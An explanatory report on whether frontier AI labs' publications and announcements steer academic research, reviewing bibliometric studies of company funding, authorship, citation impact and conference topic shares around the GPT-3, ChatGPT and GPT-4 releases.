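# How frontier AI labs' messaging shapes what academics choose to research

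## What counts as lab messaging, and how could it change academic research?

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Besides selling access to their models, they publish a great deal about research, which university researchers read, cite and argue about. Some of those researchers may also choose different problems because of what the labs publish, but this is hard to establish because the labs also give out money, release software and make real discoveries, often on the same day as the announcement.

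Researchers have no fixed definition of a "frontier" lab, but the law has begun to supply one. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute on AI safety, covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law puts further duties on "large" frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Legislators first set that threshold at $100 million, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Most studies of company influence on AI research instead use an older category, "Big Tech", which often leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, so their findings apply only partly to frontier labs.

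### What the labs put out

Lab messaging is what a lab says in public about research. It comes in at least six forms:

- A blog post. In 2025 Anthropic's Alignment Science team, which works on preventing catastrophes from future AI systems, posted Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems that team members thought important.
- A scaling paper. In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI published formulas that predict a language model's error from its size, its training data and the computing power spent on it.
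- A launch post with a benchmark table. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it set the model's scores beside those of earlier systems on benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare AI systems.
- A research agenda. Anthropic (2026), in a document dated 7 May, listed the questions its Anthropic Institute wants answered about AI's effects on the economy, security, society and AI research itself.
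- A call for proposals. In December 2023 OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside work on controlling AI systems smarter than people.
- A remark by a lab scientist. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on large language models.

Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Rejoinder* that frontier labs release much of their research as reports that cannot wait for peer review. A doctoral student can read such a report and start a project on the day it appears.

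The two Anthropic documents look alike, but only the 2026 agenda comes with promises of support for researchers. The 2025 post is close to pure messaging, since the team says that it hopes to stimulate outside work but that the post is not a list of directions for which it provides research support. The 2026 agenda comes with promises of more detailed data on how people use AI at work, research tools, and a four-month funded fellowship with mentors from the institute. If economists take up the agenda's questions about jobs, the data may have drawn them, and they might have asked much the same questions without the list.

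### How academics publish, and how they choose a subject

An academic AI paper usually appears first as a preprint, a manuscript its authors post online before peer review. They then submit it to a yearly conference, which in this field counts for more than most journals. The best-known general conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. About three reviewers read and score each paper, and an area chair, a more senior researcher, weighs the scores and recommends a decision. NeurIPS (2025) reported 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances, just under a quarter.

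NeurIPS submissions rose from 9,122 in 2021 to 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). The paper also describes two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS gave a sample of papers to two independent committees. In each experiment, a paper that got past one committee had only about an even chance with the other.

A good deal rides on these uncertain verdicts. Hiring committees, funders and promotion panels treat an ICLR acceptance as evidence of quality, according to Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026), in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. They fitted a model to the first-round scores of 40,458 papers under review for ICLR 2027 and estimated that a paper in the top tenth by quality faces a one-in-four chance of rejection, up from one in eight in 2023. (Quality in their model means whatever a paper's reviewers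 agree on, so a fashion that every reviewer shares would count as quality too.)

A student who needs a few acceptances to find a job has a reason to work on something reviewers already recognise. The most detailed testimony comes from *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. One said that anyone who tries to break with the dominant approach gets bad reviews. Most did not go that far and complained instead that the field's growth had left reviewing to junior people. But several said they took on safe, obvious projects early in their careers to hedge against riskier ones.

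Researchers outside AI show the same caution. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (Foster and Rzhetsky, 2013) studied published work in biomedicine and chemistry. It found that papers exploring new relationships between chemicals had a higher expected reward than conservative ones, but not by enough to offset their greater chance of being ignored.

A professor has more freedom than a student to change topics, but also more to lose: years of expertise, a group trained in one set of methods, and grants tied to stated aims. In *Bread Upon the Waters*, a study of research published by American companies, Shvadron (2025) stresses that changing direction is hard for scientists in general. He argues that company papers work mostly by drawing attention to a firm's research among academics already working on related problems. If he is right, a lab's message would typically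 shift the emphasis within an existing research programme, which a count of topics could easily miss.

### Four routes from a lab to an academic's choice

The most innocent way lab messaging can change academic research is by informing academics about what works. Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees described a recurring pattern in which a key paper appears and a wave of others then applies its method to one task after another. One interviewee called this "picking the low-hanging fruit". This can happen without any company paying for it or even wanting it. Shvadron likewise treats publication as a channel of influence separate from funding, collaboration and other direct ties.

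With this route, the effect of the message is hard to separate from the effect of the discovery. In 1986 two IBM researchers found a material that superconducts, carrying current without resistance, at unusually high temperatures. By Shvadron's count, 6,166 papers by authors outside IBM cited theirs. Physicists changed course because of the material's properties, and they would presumably have done the same if a university had announced it, so it would be odd to credit IBM's messaging.

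On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. *Exploring Collaborative Debating Models for the future of science* (2026) concludes from this that a company can already select research problems and release a body of work around which scientists then organise their activity. The company controls which problems are selected, even though it has no control over whether the proofs are true.

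Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), in *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs, almost all of them before that release but after several earlier announcements. Of those who answered the question, 69.9% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Some may have been reacting to the labs' announcements and others to what the models could do when they tried them, but the question did not cover reasons, so the answers cannot separate the two.

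Labs can also influence research through rewards. Academics want citations, favourable reviews and jobs, and a lab can change which work earns them. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of language researchers, 82% expected private firms to produce the most-cited work of the following ten years, and 74% thought those firms had too much influence. Researchers who expect firms to lead in citations have a reason to work on similar subjects, whatever they think of the firms. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a figure that 70% of new doctorate holders go straight into industry. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) suggests that graduates and established researchers may drift towards topics that would help them get hired, but notes that this influence is hard to measure.

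Companies can also influence research through grants, fellowships and sponsored laboratories. According to *Community Driven Approaches to Research in Technology & Society CCC Workshop Report* (2024), participants at a computing-research workshop repeatedly worried that corporate funding steers which problems look valuable, and they said much the same of government funding. For *A Study of Industry Influence in the Field of AI Research* (2025), Berman, Williams and Cohen interviewed 90 university academics. These academics used industry's interest to pursue their own goals, but sometimes put the companies' goals first. Some of the pressure came from national research funders and university leaders, who had encouraged these ties with industry.

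The last route is tools and model access. Most academics cannot train a frontier model. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary of a *Science* article, lists computing power, large datasets and skilled researchers as ingredients that industry increasingly dominates. The models and tools that companies release are therefore much easier to study than those they don't. Gururaja and colleagues describe shared software as a form of implicit funding, and one of their interviewees said that "things that software makes easy, people are going to do". Labs don't always provide access for free. Among the young mathematicians who paid for or received an AI subscription, 62% paid at least part of the cost themselves and 12% had free access from a lab.

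Only information and rewards can work through messaging alone. A lab that publishes a convincing result can change a professor's estimate of which methods will succeed and what reviewers expect to see in a paper. By contrast, OpenAI's 2023 call for proposals would have been only a research agenda without its $10 million, and a launch post without a model gives an academic a table of scores but nothing to run. Jobs are a mixed case. A lab's posts would matter less to students if it had no positions to fill, but a student guessing which skills the lab wants has little to go on except what it publishes.

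A single release often uses several routes at once. Google released BERT, a language model, in 2018 as both a paper with record benchmark scores and a free model that anyone could adapt. Gururaja and colleagues calculate that by 2021, 46.7% of the papers in the main archive of computational linguistics cited it. That figure measures how central BERT had become, but not how many of those authors were drawn by the idea, by the scores that reviewers would want to see beaten, or by the free download.

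### What might change, and what would count as evidence

Lab messaging could affect three parts of academic research. Topic choice is what academics write papers about. Funding is what they ask for money to study and what funders agree to support. Benchmark adoption is which tests academics use to show that their methods work. One of these can change without the others. For example, a group may start reporting scores on a lab's favoured benchmark but keep studying the same subject.

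Most of the evidence on research topics comes from bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications and their authors, subjects, funders and citations. The basic measure here is topic share, the percentage of papers in a venue or year that are on a given subject. Raw counts are misleading in a field growing this quickly. If a subject had 500 submissions at NeurIPS in 2021 and 1,000 in 2025, its share would have fallen from 5.5% to 4.6%, because total submissions more than doubled.

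Researchers must also choose how to measure company involvement. *Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sorts conference papers by whether their authors work at universities, companies or both. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) criticizes most studies' reliance on such affiliations and instead looks at the funders that authors thank in their acknowledgements. A study of messaging needs to find professors who changed subject after reading a lab's blog post, but neither method detects them if they have no company co-author or grant.

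Evidence that a lab's message changed academic work comes in four grades, from weakest to strongest.

1. Two trends rise together. Labs publish more on a subject, and so do academics. This is the easiest pattern to find and it proves very little, since both groups may be responding to the same thing, most often a method that has started to work.

2. The change follows a dated message. A topic share that was flat before a lab's paper and climbs after it is more telling. Timing needs care, though. Authors submit to NeurIPS in May for a meeting in December, so a rise at the December conference can hardly be due to a post from July. Labs also tend to publish on subjects that are already moving, and a launch date usually marks the arrival of a new tool as well as a new message.

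3. The same researchers change subject. Topic shares can shift without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers bring new interests with them. The number of people publishing in computational linguistics venues went from 715 in 1980 to 17,829 in 2022, by Gururaja and colleagues' count, so this is a serious possibility. Following individuals deals with it. Shvadron compared academics' papers that cite a company's paper with the same authors' earlier work, scoring how closely each text resembled the company's. The citing papers were closer, by 0.118 on a scale where the average was 0.679. That fits the idea that company papers pull academics towards them. It also fits an academic who had already decided to move and then cited whatever was relevant in the new area.

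4. A comparison group shows what would have happened otherwise. The missing quantity is the counterfactual: what academics would have studied had the lab not published. Nobody can observe it, so researchers look for similar people or papers that the message did not reach. *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021) does this for a neighbouring question, matching academics who left for industry with similar peers who stayed.

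Shvadron says that a causal claim about academics' direction would require knowing what they would otherwise have studied, and he leaves that to future work. His paper does contain a strong design for testing cause. Journals used to group accepted papers into issues roughly by date, so some company papers happened to appear beside work by famous scientists and drew extra readers for reasons unrelated to their content. He uses this to measure what firms gain when outsiders build on their research, not to test whether those outsiders would otherwise have studied something else.

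Interviews fall outside this ranking. A researcher who explains why she dropped a project can identify the route directly, which citation counts cannot do, but 26 or even 90 such accounts cannot establish how large the effect is across a field. People also don't always know or report their own motives accurately, and it is easier to tell an interviewer "the method worked" than "I thought it would get me hired".

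## How much AI research do companies write and fund, and do their ideas spread further?

Companies write or fund between about 2% and more than a third of AI papers, depending on which papers are included and how a company paper is defined. Their papers get more citations than other papers. It is less clear whether their ideas also spread further, and the researchers who tested this most directly got two different answers from the same data.

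A lab could hardly influence academics who ignored its papers, so it helps to know how much research companies produce and how many people use it. These counts are only a first step toward finding out which academics changed topics.

### Counting money and counting authors

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, by Gnewuch, Ruas, Wahle and Gipp, examines the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share with company funding rose from 0.6% in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. From 2018 to 2022, public bodies and non-profits supported 51% of papers, while companies supported about 10%.

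The true share for companies is probably higher. Researchers sometimes forget to thank a funder, and free computing time or model access may never appear in the acknowledgements. NeurIPS is also missing from the ten conferences, because the study could not match it in Scopus, the publication database it used. That is a serious gap, since Google researchers presented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, at NeurIPS in 2017.

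Counting papers by their authors' employers usually gives higher percentages than counting them by funder, which is how Gnewuch and colleagues explain their lower figures. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson described a similar rise between 2016 and 2020 in their 2023 *Science* article, which MIT IDE summarised. Ahmed and Wahed had already found the trend in 2020, in 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences. Large technology companies took part increasingly after 2012, when deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, began to spread.

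In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) used a language model to sort AI preprints by their authors' employers. Among the papers it could sort, the share with at least one company author fell from 38% in 2021 to 35% in 2025, but the model could not sort 37% of the 2025 papers. Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of the unsorted papers from each year by hand. If the other unsorted papers divide in the same proportions, the share would be about 36% in both years.

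Samples of 50 are too small to show much more than that. For example, after the same adjustment, papers written only by company staff seem to double between 2023 and 2024, but most of the extra growth comes from the hand checks, which found about three such papers in the 2023 sample and seven in the 2024 sample.

*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covered five leading conferences, including NeurIPS, from 2014 to 2024. It examined papers reporting experiments, which make up over 90% of the total. The share with a company author peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has dropped noticeably since. Companies' output could still have grown, because these conferences published ten times as many papers in 2024 as in 2014. The falling share therefore doesn't support the paper's conclusion that companies now publish fewer papers.

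*Investigating Industry–Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence* reports a similar pattern for papers that companies and universities write together. Such collaboration rose well above its level of around 2010, then declined. Microsoft Research Asia and Alibaba lead the paper's list of companies by number of papers, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is in the top ten.

Some counts are much lower. *Firms' influence on the evolution of published knowledge* (Jee and Sohn, 2022) found company authors on 12% of papers in 20 leading journals and conferences from 2006 to 2016, but counted only companies that also sponsored one of the conferences. *Big Tech influence over AI research revisited* (Giziński, Kaczyńska and colleagues, 2023) found authors from 17 large technology companies on only about 2% of 166,455 papers up to 2020. Its sample came from searching titles and abstracts across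 all of science for AI terms, so it includes many medical researchers who use machine learning on scans or genes. Poleg, whose online dashboard also draws on a very broad database, describes papers with company authors as a small minority in 2025.

| Source | Papers | What makes it a company paper | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giziński and colleagues | AI papers from all fields, to 2020 | An author at one of 17 large technology companies | About 2% |
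| Gnewuch and colleagues | Ten conferences, 2018–2022 | Thanks a company for funding | About 10% |
| Jee and Sohn | 20 journals and conferences, 2006–2016 | An author at a company that sponsors one of the conferences | 12% |
| Maganur and Kejriwal | AI preprints, 2025 | Any company author | 35% of the papers they could sort |

It is hard to argue from any of these counts that companies "dominate" AI research by volume, though they are much more visible at the leading conferences than in the literature as a whole.

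Gnewuch and colleagues suggest that companies' share of conference papers fell after about 2020 because companies started to release important work themselves, citing the reports on Meta's LLaMA and OpenAI's GPT-4 as examples. Both reports came out in 2023, after the study's data end, so they cannot explain a fall between 2020 and 2022. The explanation fits Coakley and colleagues' longer series better. If it is right, conference counts increasingly leave out the reports and posts that make up much of lab messaging.

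### Do company-funded papers get more citations?

Company-funded research spreads much further, as measured by citations. In Gnewuch and colleagues' data, company-funded papers had an average of 304 citations, papers with other funding had 171, and papers with no named funder had 49. The medians were 86, 44 and 10, so a few famous papers cannot account for the whole gap.

I would trust the order more than the levels.

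Multiplying the average citation counts by the number of papers gives about 6.7 million citations, but the abstract reports roughly 2.3 million for the same papers. The comparison of averages also doesn't adjust for a paper's age or subject.

The authors propose a new measure, the Citation Preference Ratio, to compare groups of different sizes. It divides the citations that a group of papers receives from AI papers by the number it would receive if every paper got the same amount:

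CPR = citations to the group ÷ (all citations × the group's share of all papers)

If companies funded 10 of 100 papers, and those 10 received 300 of the 2,000 citations, their ratio would be 1.5, because a proportional share would be 200. The ratio for company-funded papers passed 1 in 2021, so AI researchers had begun to cite them more than their numbers would predict. The paper also reports that unfunded papers had a higher ratio than company-funded ones until 2022, which is hard to reconcile with unfunded papers averaging 49 citations and company-funded ones 304.

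A ratio above 1 need not mean that academics prefer companies' ideas. The study gives the example of PyTorch, a free software library from Meta for building neural networks. Researchers who use PyTorch often cite its paper, whatever they are studying.

Two of the study's other statistics are unreliable. According to the abstract, 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of unfunded papers. The authors do not show how they calculated these percentages, but dividing each group's h-index by its number of papers reproduces all three. A group has an h-index of 570 if 570 of its papers have at least 570 citations each, but it does not have 571 papers with at least 571 each.

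| Funding | h-index | Papers | h-index ÷ papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 570 | 4,801 | 12% |
| Public or non-profit | 893 | 25,190 | 4% |
| None named | 380 | 19,820 | 2% |

This calculation favours small groups. If every paper had exactly 50 citations, a group of 100 papers and a group of 1,000 would both have an h-index of 50, but the small group would score 50% and the large one 5%. The threshold for success also differed between groups, at 570 citations for company-funded papers and 893 for publicly funded ones. A fair test would use the same threshold for all papers. Until someone runs one, the medians are the better guide, and by that measure company-funded papers have about twice the citations of other funded papers, rather than three times.

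The other mistake is overstating how much funding explains. The authors report a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and conclude that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variance. But the share of variance is the square of the correlation, which is about 0.018, or 1.8%. (They also attribute the correlation to Levene's test, which compares how spread out several groups are and does not produce a correlation.) Knowing who paid for a paper therefore helps very little in predicting how many citations it will get, because papers within each group differ so much.

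The "greater insularity" in the paper's full title is doubtful too. Company-funded papers cite one another more than the average for all three groups, by 2 percentage points, but the tendency to cite within the group is even stronger among publicly funded papers and among unfunded ones.

In papers with public or non-profit funding, the average share of references that went to company-funded work grew by 44% between 2018 and 2022. Some of that growth came from there being much more company-funded work to cite. Still, it is the clearest sign in the study that researchers without company funding were drawing more on company-funded work.

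Other researchers find a similar citation advantage when they look at who wrote the papers instead of who funded them. In *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications*, Färber and Tampakis (2023) measured citations and online attention, and later researchers cite them for the finding that papers with company authors attract more citations. In *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) adjusted for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige, and still found that teams made up only of company researchers were more likely to write highly cited papers. These teams were also several times more likely to produce a model with record results, which gives others an obvious reason to cite them.

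### Following an idea from paper to paper

Citations to a paper do not show which of its ideas, if any, the citing authors took up. Giziński and colleagues tried to measure this with the meme score, which Kuhn, Perc and Helbing introduced in 2014. A meme here is an idea that people copy from one another, represented by a noun phrase in a paper's abstract, such as "random neural network".

The score is high when a phrase is common and when authors tend to use it after citing a paper that uses it, but seldom otherwise:

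meme score = frequency × sticking factor ÷ sparking factor

Giziński and colleagues explain it with a toy example of six papers, in which papers 1, 2 and 3 contain the phrase.

- The frequency is the share of all papers that contain the phrase, here 3/6.
- The sticking factor is the share that contain it among papers citing an earlier paper with the phrase. Papers 2, 4 and 5 cite such a paper, but only paper 2 repeats the phrase, so the factor is 1/3.
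- The sparking factor is the share that contain it among papers that do not cite any paper with the phrase. Those are papers 1, 3 and 6, and two of them contain it, which gives 2/3.

The meme score is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 ÷ 2/3, or 0.25. In this example, the phrase is less common among authors who cited it than among those who did not. Real phrases can score much higher on that comparison because most papers on other subjects never mention them.

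To compare companies with universities, the researchers calculated the sticking factor separately for each kind of source. Suppose papers 1 and 3 came from Big Tech. Paper 2 cites paper 1 and repeats the phrase, while paper 5 cites paper 3 without repeating it. Big Tech's sticking factor for this phrase is then 1/2.

Across all phrases, the researchers found no significant difference between purely academic and purely Big Tech papers. But when they compared only phrases that appeared in both groups, authors who cited the Big Tech papers were more likely to repeat a given phrase than those who cited the academic ones.

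The two results are compatible. Academics write about many more topics, and some of their specialised phrases are reused very often by the few people who work on those topics. Such phrases can raise the academic average even if Big Tech does better on every shared phrase. The like-for-like comparison is more useful for judging whether a company's name or resources help an idea spread, because it keeps the idea constant.

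Big Tech's lead on the sticking factor does not yet show influence. An author who already works on a subject will cite papers about it and use the same phrase in her abstract, which the sticking factor counts as transmission. Big Tech's ideas may also spread further because they come with better software or more data, and its lead was especially visible for data-related phrases.

Some of Big Tech's lead in the like-for-like comparison could also be a statistical artifact if that comparison, like the first, left out every phrase with a sticking factor of zero. If only two papers could have picked up a phrase, its factor can be 0, 1/2 or 1, so removing the zeros leaves only high scores. Big Tech wrote only about 0.5% of the papers on its own, so its phrases will often have had few chances to spread.

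The data also leave out much of the relevant work. The researchers needed a DOI, a permanent identifier that many publishers assign, to look up authors' employers, so they dropped 138,878 papers without one. ICLR papers, for example, usually have none. The researchers drew their list of companies from the world's 60 largest by market value between 2016 and 2019, which leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic. Giziński and colleagues add that standard databases do not index these labs' publications properly. The data stop in 2020, so the results cover Google, Microsoft and their peers in the years before ChatGPT.

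### Do company papers set the direction of the field?

Jee and Sohn divided a citation network of 56,981 papers into communities such as robotics and computer vision. In each of the 22 largest, they traced the "main path", the chain of citations that most often links earlier papers to later ones. They then counted how many citation steps separated each paper from the nearest main path.

After allowing for the authors' track records, the year and several other differences, papers with a company author were about 0.49 steps closer to a main path than other papers, and papers by company staff alone were about 0.75 steps closer than papers with no company author. These effects are small. The average distance was 8.02 steps on a scale capped at 9, so most papers were far from a main path, and adding company authorship to the statistical model raised the share of variation it explained only from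 12.95% to 13.31%.

Companies may also choose what to publish more carefully than universities do. Jee and Sohn note that companies can release only part of their findings, and that the academics who co-author papers with them tend to have stronger records than average. A company could therefore look influential because it publishes its best work with strong academics, even if it hasn't changed what other researchers study.

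Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, used software to infer the topics of AI preprints and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Research involving companies was less varied and more influential than academic research, and it concentrated on deep learning that needs a lot of data and computing power. Companies did less work on other AI methods, on ethical and social effects, and on uses such as health.

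Klinger and colleagues also discuss forces that would narrow AI research without any push from companies. A researcher gains more from improving the dominant technology than from maintaining an alternative, even if the field as a whole would be better off with both. Deep learning also benefited by luck from graphics processors, chips that manufacturers had developed for video games. Universities and companies could both have converged on deep learning for these reasons.

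Liang and colleagues found that purely academic teams produced more novel work than teams involving companies, which fits the worry about narrowing. Jee and Sohn found almost the opposite, that joint papers combined more unusual pairs of topics than papers without company authors. The two studies cover different periods, and novelty is hard to measure, so relying on either result would be unwise.

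*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (Zhao, Zhao and Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that academics and companies are working on similar things. Zhao and colleagues compared academic and company papers on language processing from 2000 to 2022, including the specific methods and datasets in them. The two sides' papers became more alike, particularly after major technical changes. Each side cited the other, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that each adapted to the other. That is plausible, since companies hire many people straight from universities and those people bring their interests with them.

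### What citations can and cannot say about topic choice

A citation shows that an author knew about a paper and found some use for it. Across thousands of papers, citations can show which work academics build on, roughly when they started using it, and whether people outside the companies are interested in it. On this evidence, academics clearly read and use what companies publish.

But citations can mismeasure a lab's influence on which topics researchers choose. A researcher who has worked on Swahili translation for ten years might compare her system with GPT-4 in 2024 and cite OpenAI's report. Her citation would count towards OpenAI's influence even though her subject had not changed. A student might read a lab's blog post, drop his project and move to a new area, where he cites only conference papers by other academics. His citations would not reflect the lab's influence on his choice.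 There is no reason to expect these two errors to cancel out.

Timing is also a problem, as it was in Shvadron's study, because academics may decide to change subject before they cite a company's paper. The meme score does not solve this, and neither would a count of citations to safety papers.

It is not always clear who is influencing whom. About 14% of the authors in Jee and Sohn's data had more than one affiliation, and any of them with a company post counted as a company author, including professors who work part-time for a company. When such a professor's students follow her into a new subject, their citations may look like company influence on academia even if she influenced them only as their supervisor.

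Counting papers by topic avoids at least the first of these errors, because a paper on Swahili translation has the same topic whichever lab it cites.

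## Did conference topics change after the large language model releases?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were a minor subject at the main AI conferences until 2022 and the largest by 2025. The size of this change depends heavily on how one counts papers, and some of it began before ChatGPT came out.

### From counts to shares

Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, collected 80,814 papers accepted between 2017 and 2025 by NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, the language conference ACL and the computer vision conference CVPR. They used software to extract key phrases from the papers' titles and author-supplied keywords. Through 2022, fewer than 340 papers a year had a key phrase containing "language model", but 944 did in 2023 and 3,720 did in 2025.

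That is at least an elevenfold rise in three years, but the conferences themselves more than doubled in size over the same period. Dividing by the yearly totals gives a calmer picture:

| Year | All papers | Papers with a language-model phrase | Topic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 8,733 | Under 340 | Under 3.9% |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 7.8% |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 18.8% |

From 2023 to 2025, the number of conference papers with language models among their main phrases nearly quadrupled. Their share of all papers grew less, by a factor of about 2.4, but this was still a big change, since they now made up almost one paper in five.

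Raw paper counts can be very misleading. Papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, increased every year, from about 138 in 2017 to about 1,202 in 2025. Khanbayov and Kurban contrast this smooth growth with the sudden surge in language model papers. But as a share of all papers, reinforcement learning rose only from 5.6% to 6.1%.

Papers on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, rose from 1,696 in 2024 to 2,101 in 2025, but their share fell from 11.8% to 10.6%.

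The same problem affects the paper's test for whether a topic has "exploded", which requires its yearly count to at least triple from its 2022 level. This threshold still depends on the growth of the field, although Khanbayov and Kurban say that making it relative avoids this. The five conferences accepted 2.3 times as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so if a topic's count had just tripled by then, its share of papers would have grown by only about a third.

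The ACL totals also look too high. The dataset has 3,113 ACL papers for 2023, while *Has ACL Lost Its Crown?* (2025) counts 911. Khanbayov and Kurban say they left out workshops and "Findings", ACL's secondary track, but the totals suggest that they included some of that work. This could exaggerate the rise in the language-model share, because ACL's portion of the dataset grew from 19% in 2022 to 23% in 2025. But even if every ACL paper were about language models and no other paper were, that growth would add only about 4 points, and the share rose by at least 15.

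Khanbayov and Kurban exclude the causes of the growth in papers from their study and do not test why topics changed. In their data, research on diffusion models grew about as abruptly as research on language models, and the 2020 paper that set off the diffusion surge came from the University of California, Berkeley. A topic can therefore grow quickly without a frontier lab publishing the original idea, although OpenAI and other companies did release popular image generators based on diffusion in 2022.

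### The changing meaning of "language model"

Counting every paper that mentions language models shows a steady rise instead of the surge. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LMs* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) searched the full text of 7,650 papers from ACL and two other language conferences, EMNLP and NAACL. The share that mentioned language models at least once rose by about 5 points per conference, from 35% at ACL 2020 to 84% at EMNLP in December 2023.

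The two results are consistent if many papers already mentioned language models in passing and later papers made them a central topic. Zhu and Rzeszotarski's count includes any paper that mentions them even once, whereas a phrase has to be prominent in a paper to become a keyword.

The meaning of "language model" changed too. Zhu and Rzeszotarski compare the term to the Ship of Theseus, which kept its name while its owners replaced every plank. At EMNLP 2020, Google's BERT and its descendants made up 55% of all mentions of specific models. By EMNLP 2023 their share had fallen to 25%, and the GPT family had overtaken them with 30%.

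Counting topics by keyword can mislead. Suppose a professor studied gender bias in BERT in 2020 and gender bias in ChatGPT in 2023. A count of "language model" would show no change, even though she had moved from a free model she could take apart to a lab's commercial product she could only question from outside. A count of "large language model" would probably make her look new to the subject, even though her research question was the same.

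The shift away from the BERT family was also uneven. Zhu and Rzeszotarski ranked papers by how often they mention language models. In the top quarter, the BERT family's share of model mentions fell from 56% in 2020 to 19% in 2023, while in the bottom quarter it stayed above 40%. A topic count combines these groups, although many papers in the bottom quarter were probably just using an older model as a tool.

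### The releases on a timeline

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper in May 2020, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and announced GPT-4 in March 2023. The conference dates to compare with these are the submission deadlines.

Khanbayov and Kurban's 2023 figure is hard to attribute to ChatGPT because of the conferences' submission deadlines. The CVPR and ICLR 2023 deadlines passed before ChatGPT was released, and the main ICML and ACL deadlines fell in January, less than two months after its release. Those four conferences supplied most of the 2023 papers. Only the fifth conference, NeurIPS, with a deadline in May, gave authors much time to react.

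EMNLP is better for this purpose because its deadline falls in May or June. Zhu and Rzeszotarski's counts cover it up to 2023. *LLLMs* (Kostikova, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, gives counts for 2022 to 2024 of papers whose title or abstract contains one of 90 related terms. Its counts cover a larger set of papers from each conference, so the two columns of percentages are best read separately.

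| Conference | Papers due | Newest of the three releases by then | Mentions language models anywhere | Related term in title or abstract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNLP 2020 | June 2020 | GPT-3, days earlier | 45% | – |
| EMNLP 2021 | May 2021 | GPT-3 | 54% | – |
| EMNLP 2022 | June 2022 | GPT-3 | 69% | 38% |
| EMNLP 2023 | June 2023 | GPT-4 | 84% | 56% |
| EMNLP 2024 | June 2024 | GPT-4 | – | 81% |

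The share of papers that mention language models anywhere rose by 15 points in the year before ChatGPT's release, and by another 15 in the year that included the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. Equal gains get harder as a share approaches 100%, so there may have been some acceleration. On the stricter measure, the larger rise came a year later, between June 2023 and June 2024.

The best sign of a sudden change comes from ICLR. In Kostikova and colleagues' counts, papers with a related term made up 13% of ICLR 2022, 16% of ICLR 2023 and 30% of ICLR 2024. Authors submitted to the 2023 conference two months before ChatGPT's release and to the 2024 conference ten months after it. Part of the rise may be due to the list of terms, which the researchers built from papers published since 2022. It includes newer vocabulary such as "jailbreaking" (tricking a model into breaking its rules), so it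 will tend to find more papers in later years.

The average number of times a paper mentioned language models also rose sharply. Until 2021 it grew roughly in line with the share of papers that mentioned them. It began to rise faster than that share in 2022, before ChatGPT, and by EMNLP 2023 it was 168% higher than expected from the share alone. The average, calculated from Zhu and Rzeszotarski's figures, went from about 4 mentions per paper at ACL 2020 to about 16 at ACL 2023 and 27 at EMNLP 2023. The last increase came between submission deadlines in January and June. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have done more to make language models the centre of papers than to bring them into papers that would otherwise not have mentioned them.

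GPT-3 had no comparable effect on the keyword counts. The keywords appeared in fewer than 4% of papers for more than two years after its release. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a detailed paper, but researchers at first had to join a waiting list to use it, whereas anyone could try ChatGPT. The lag was even longer for OpenAI's January 2020 scaling paper. "Scaling laws" was a key phrase in only 10 papers in 2023 and 63 in 2025.

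### Did the same researchers change subject?

These counts mix newcomers with established researchers. In *The Future of NLP May Not Be at NLP Conferences*, Jurgens (2026) followed 4,181 researchers who published at least three papers on language processing between 2015 and 2020 and were still active afterwards. On average, language conferences and journals published nearly 80% of these researchers' papers until 2020 and 63% in 2025. The share published in general machine learning venues, such as NeurIPS and ICLR, rose from about 4% in 2015 to 31% in 2025.

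The shift came between 2020 and 2022, so it also began before ChatGPT. Many of the papers that introduced the new methods, including the GPT-3 paper at NeurIPS, had appeared at machine learning conferences, which gave language researchers a reason to turn to those conferences too.

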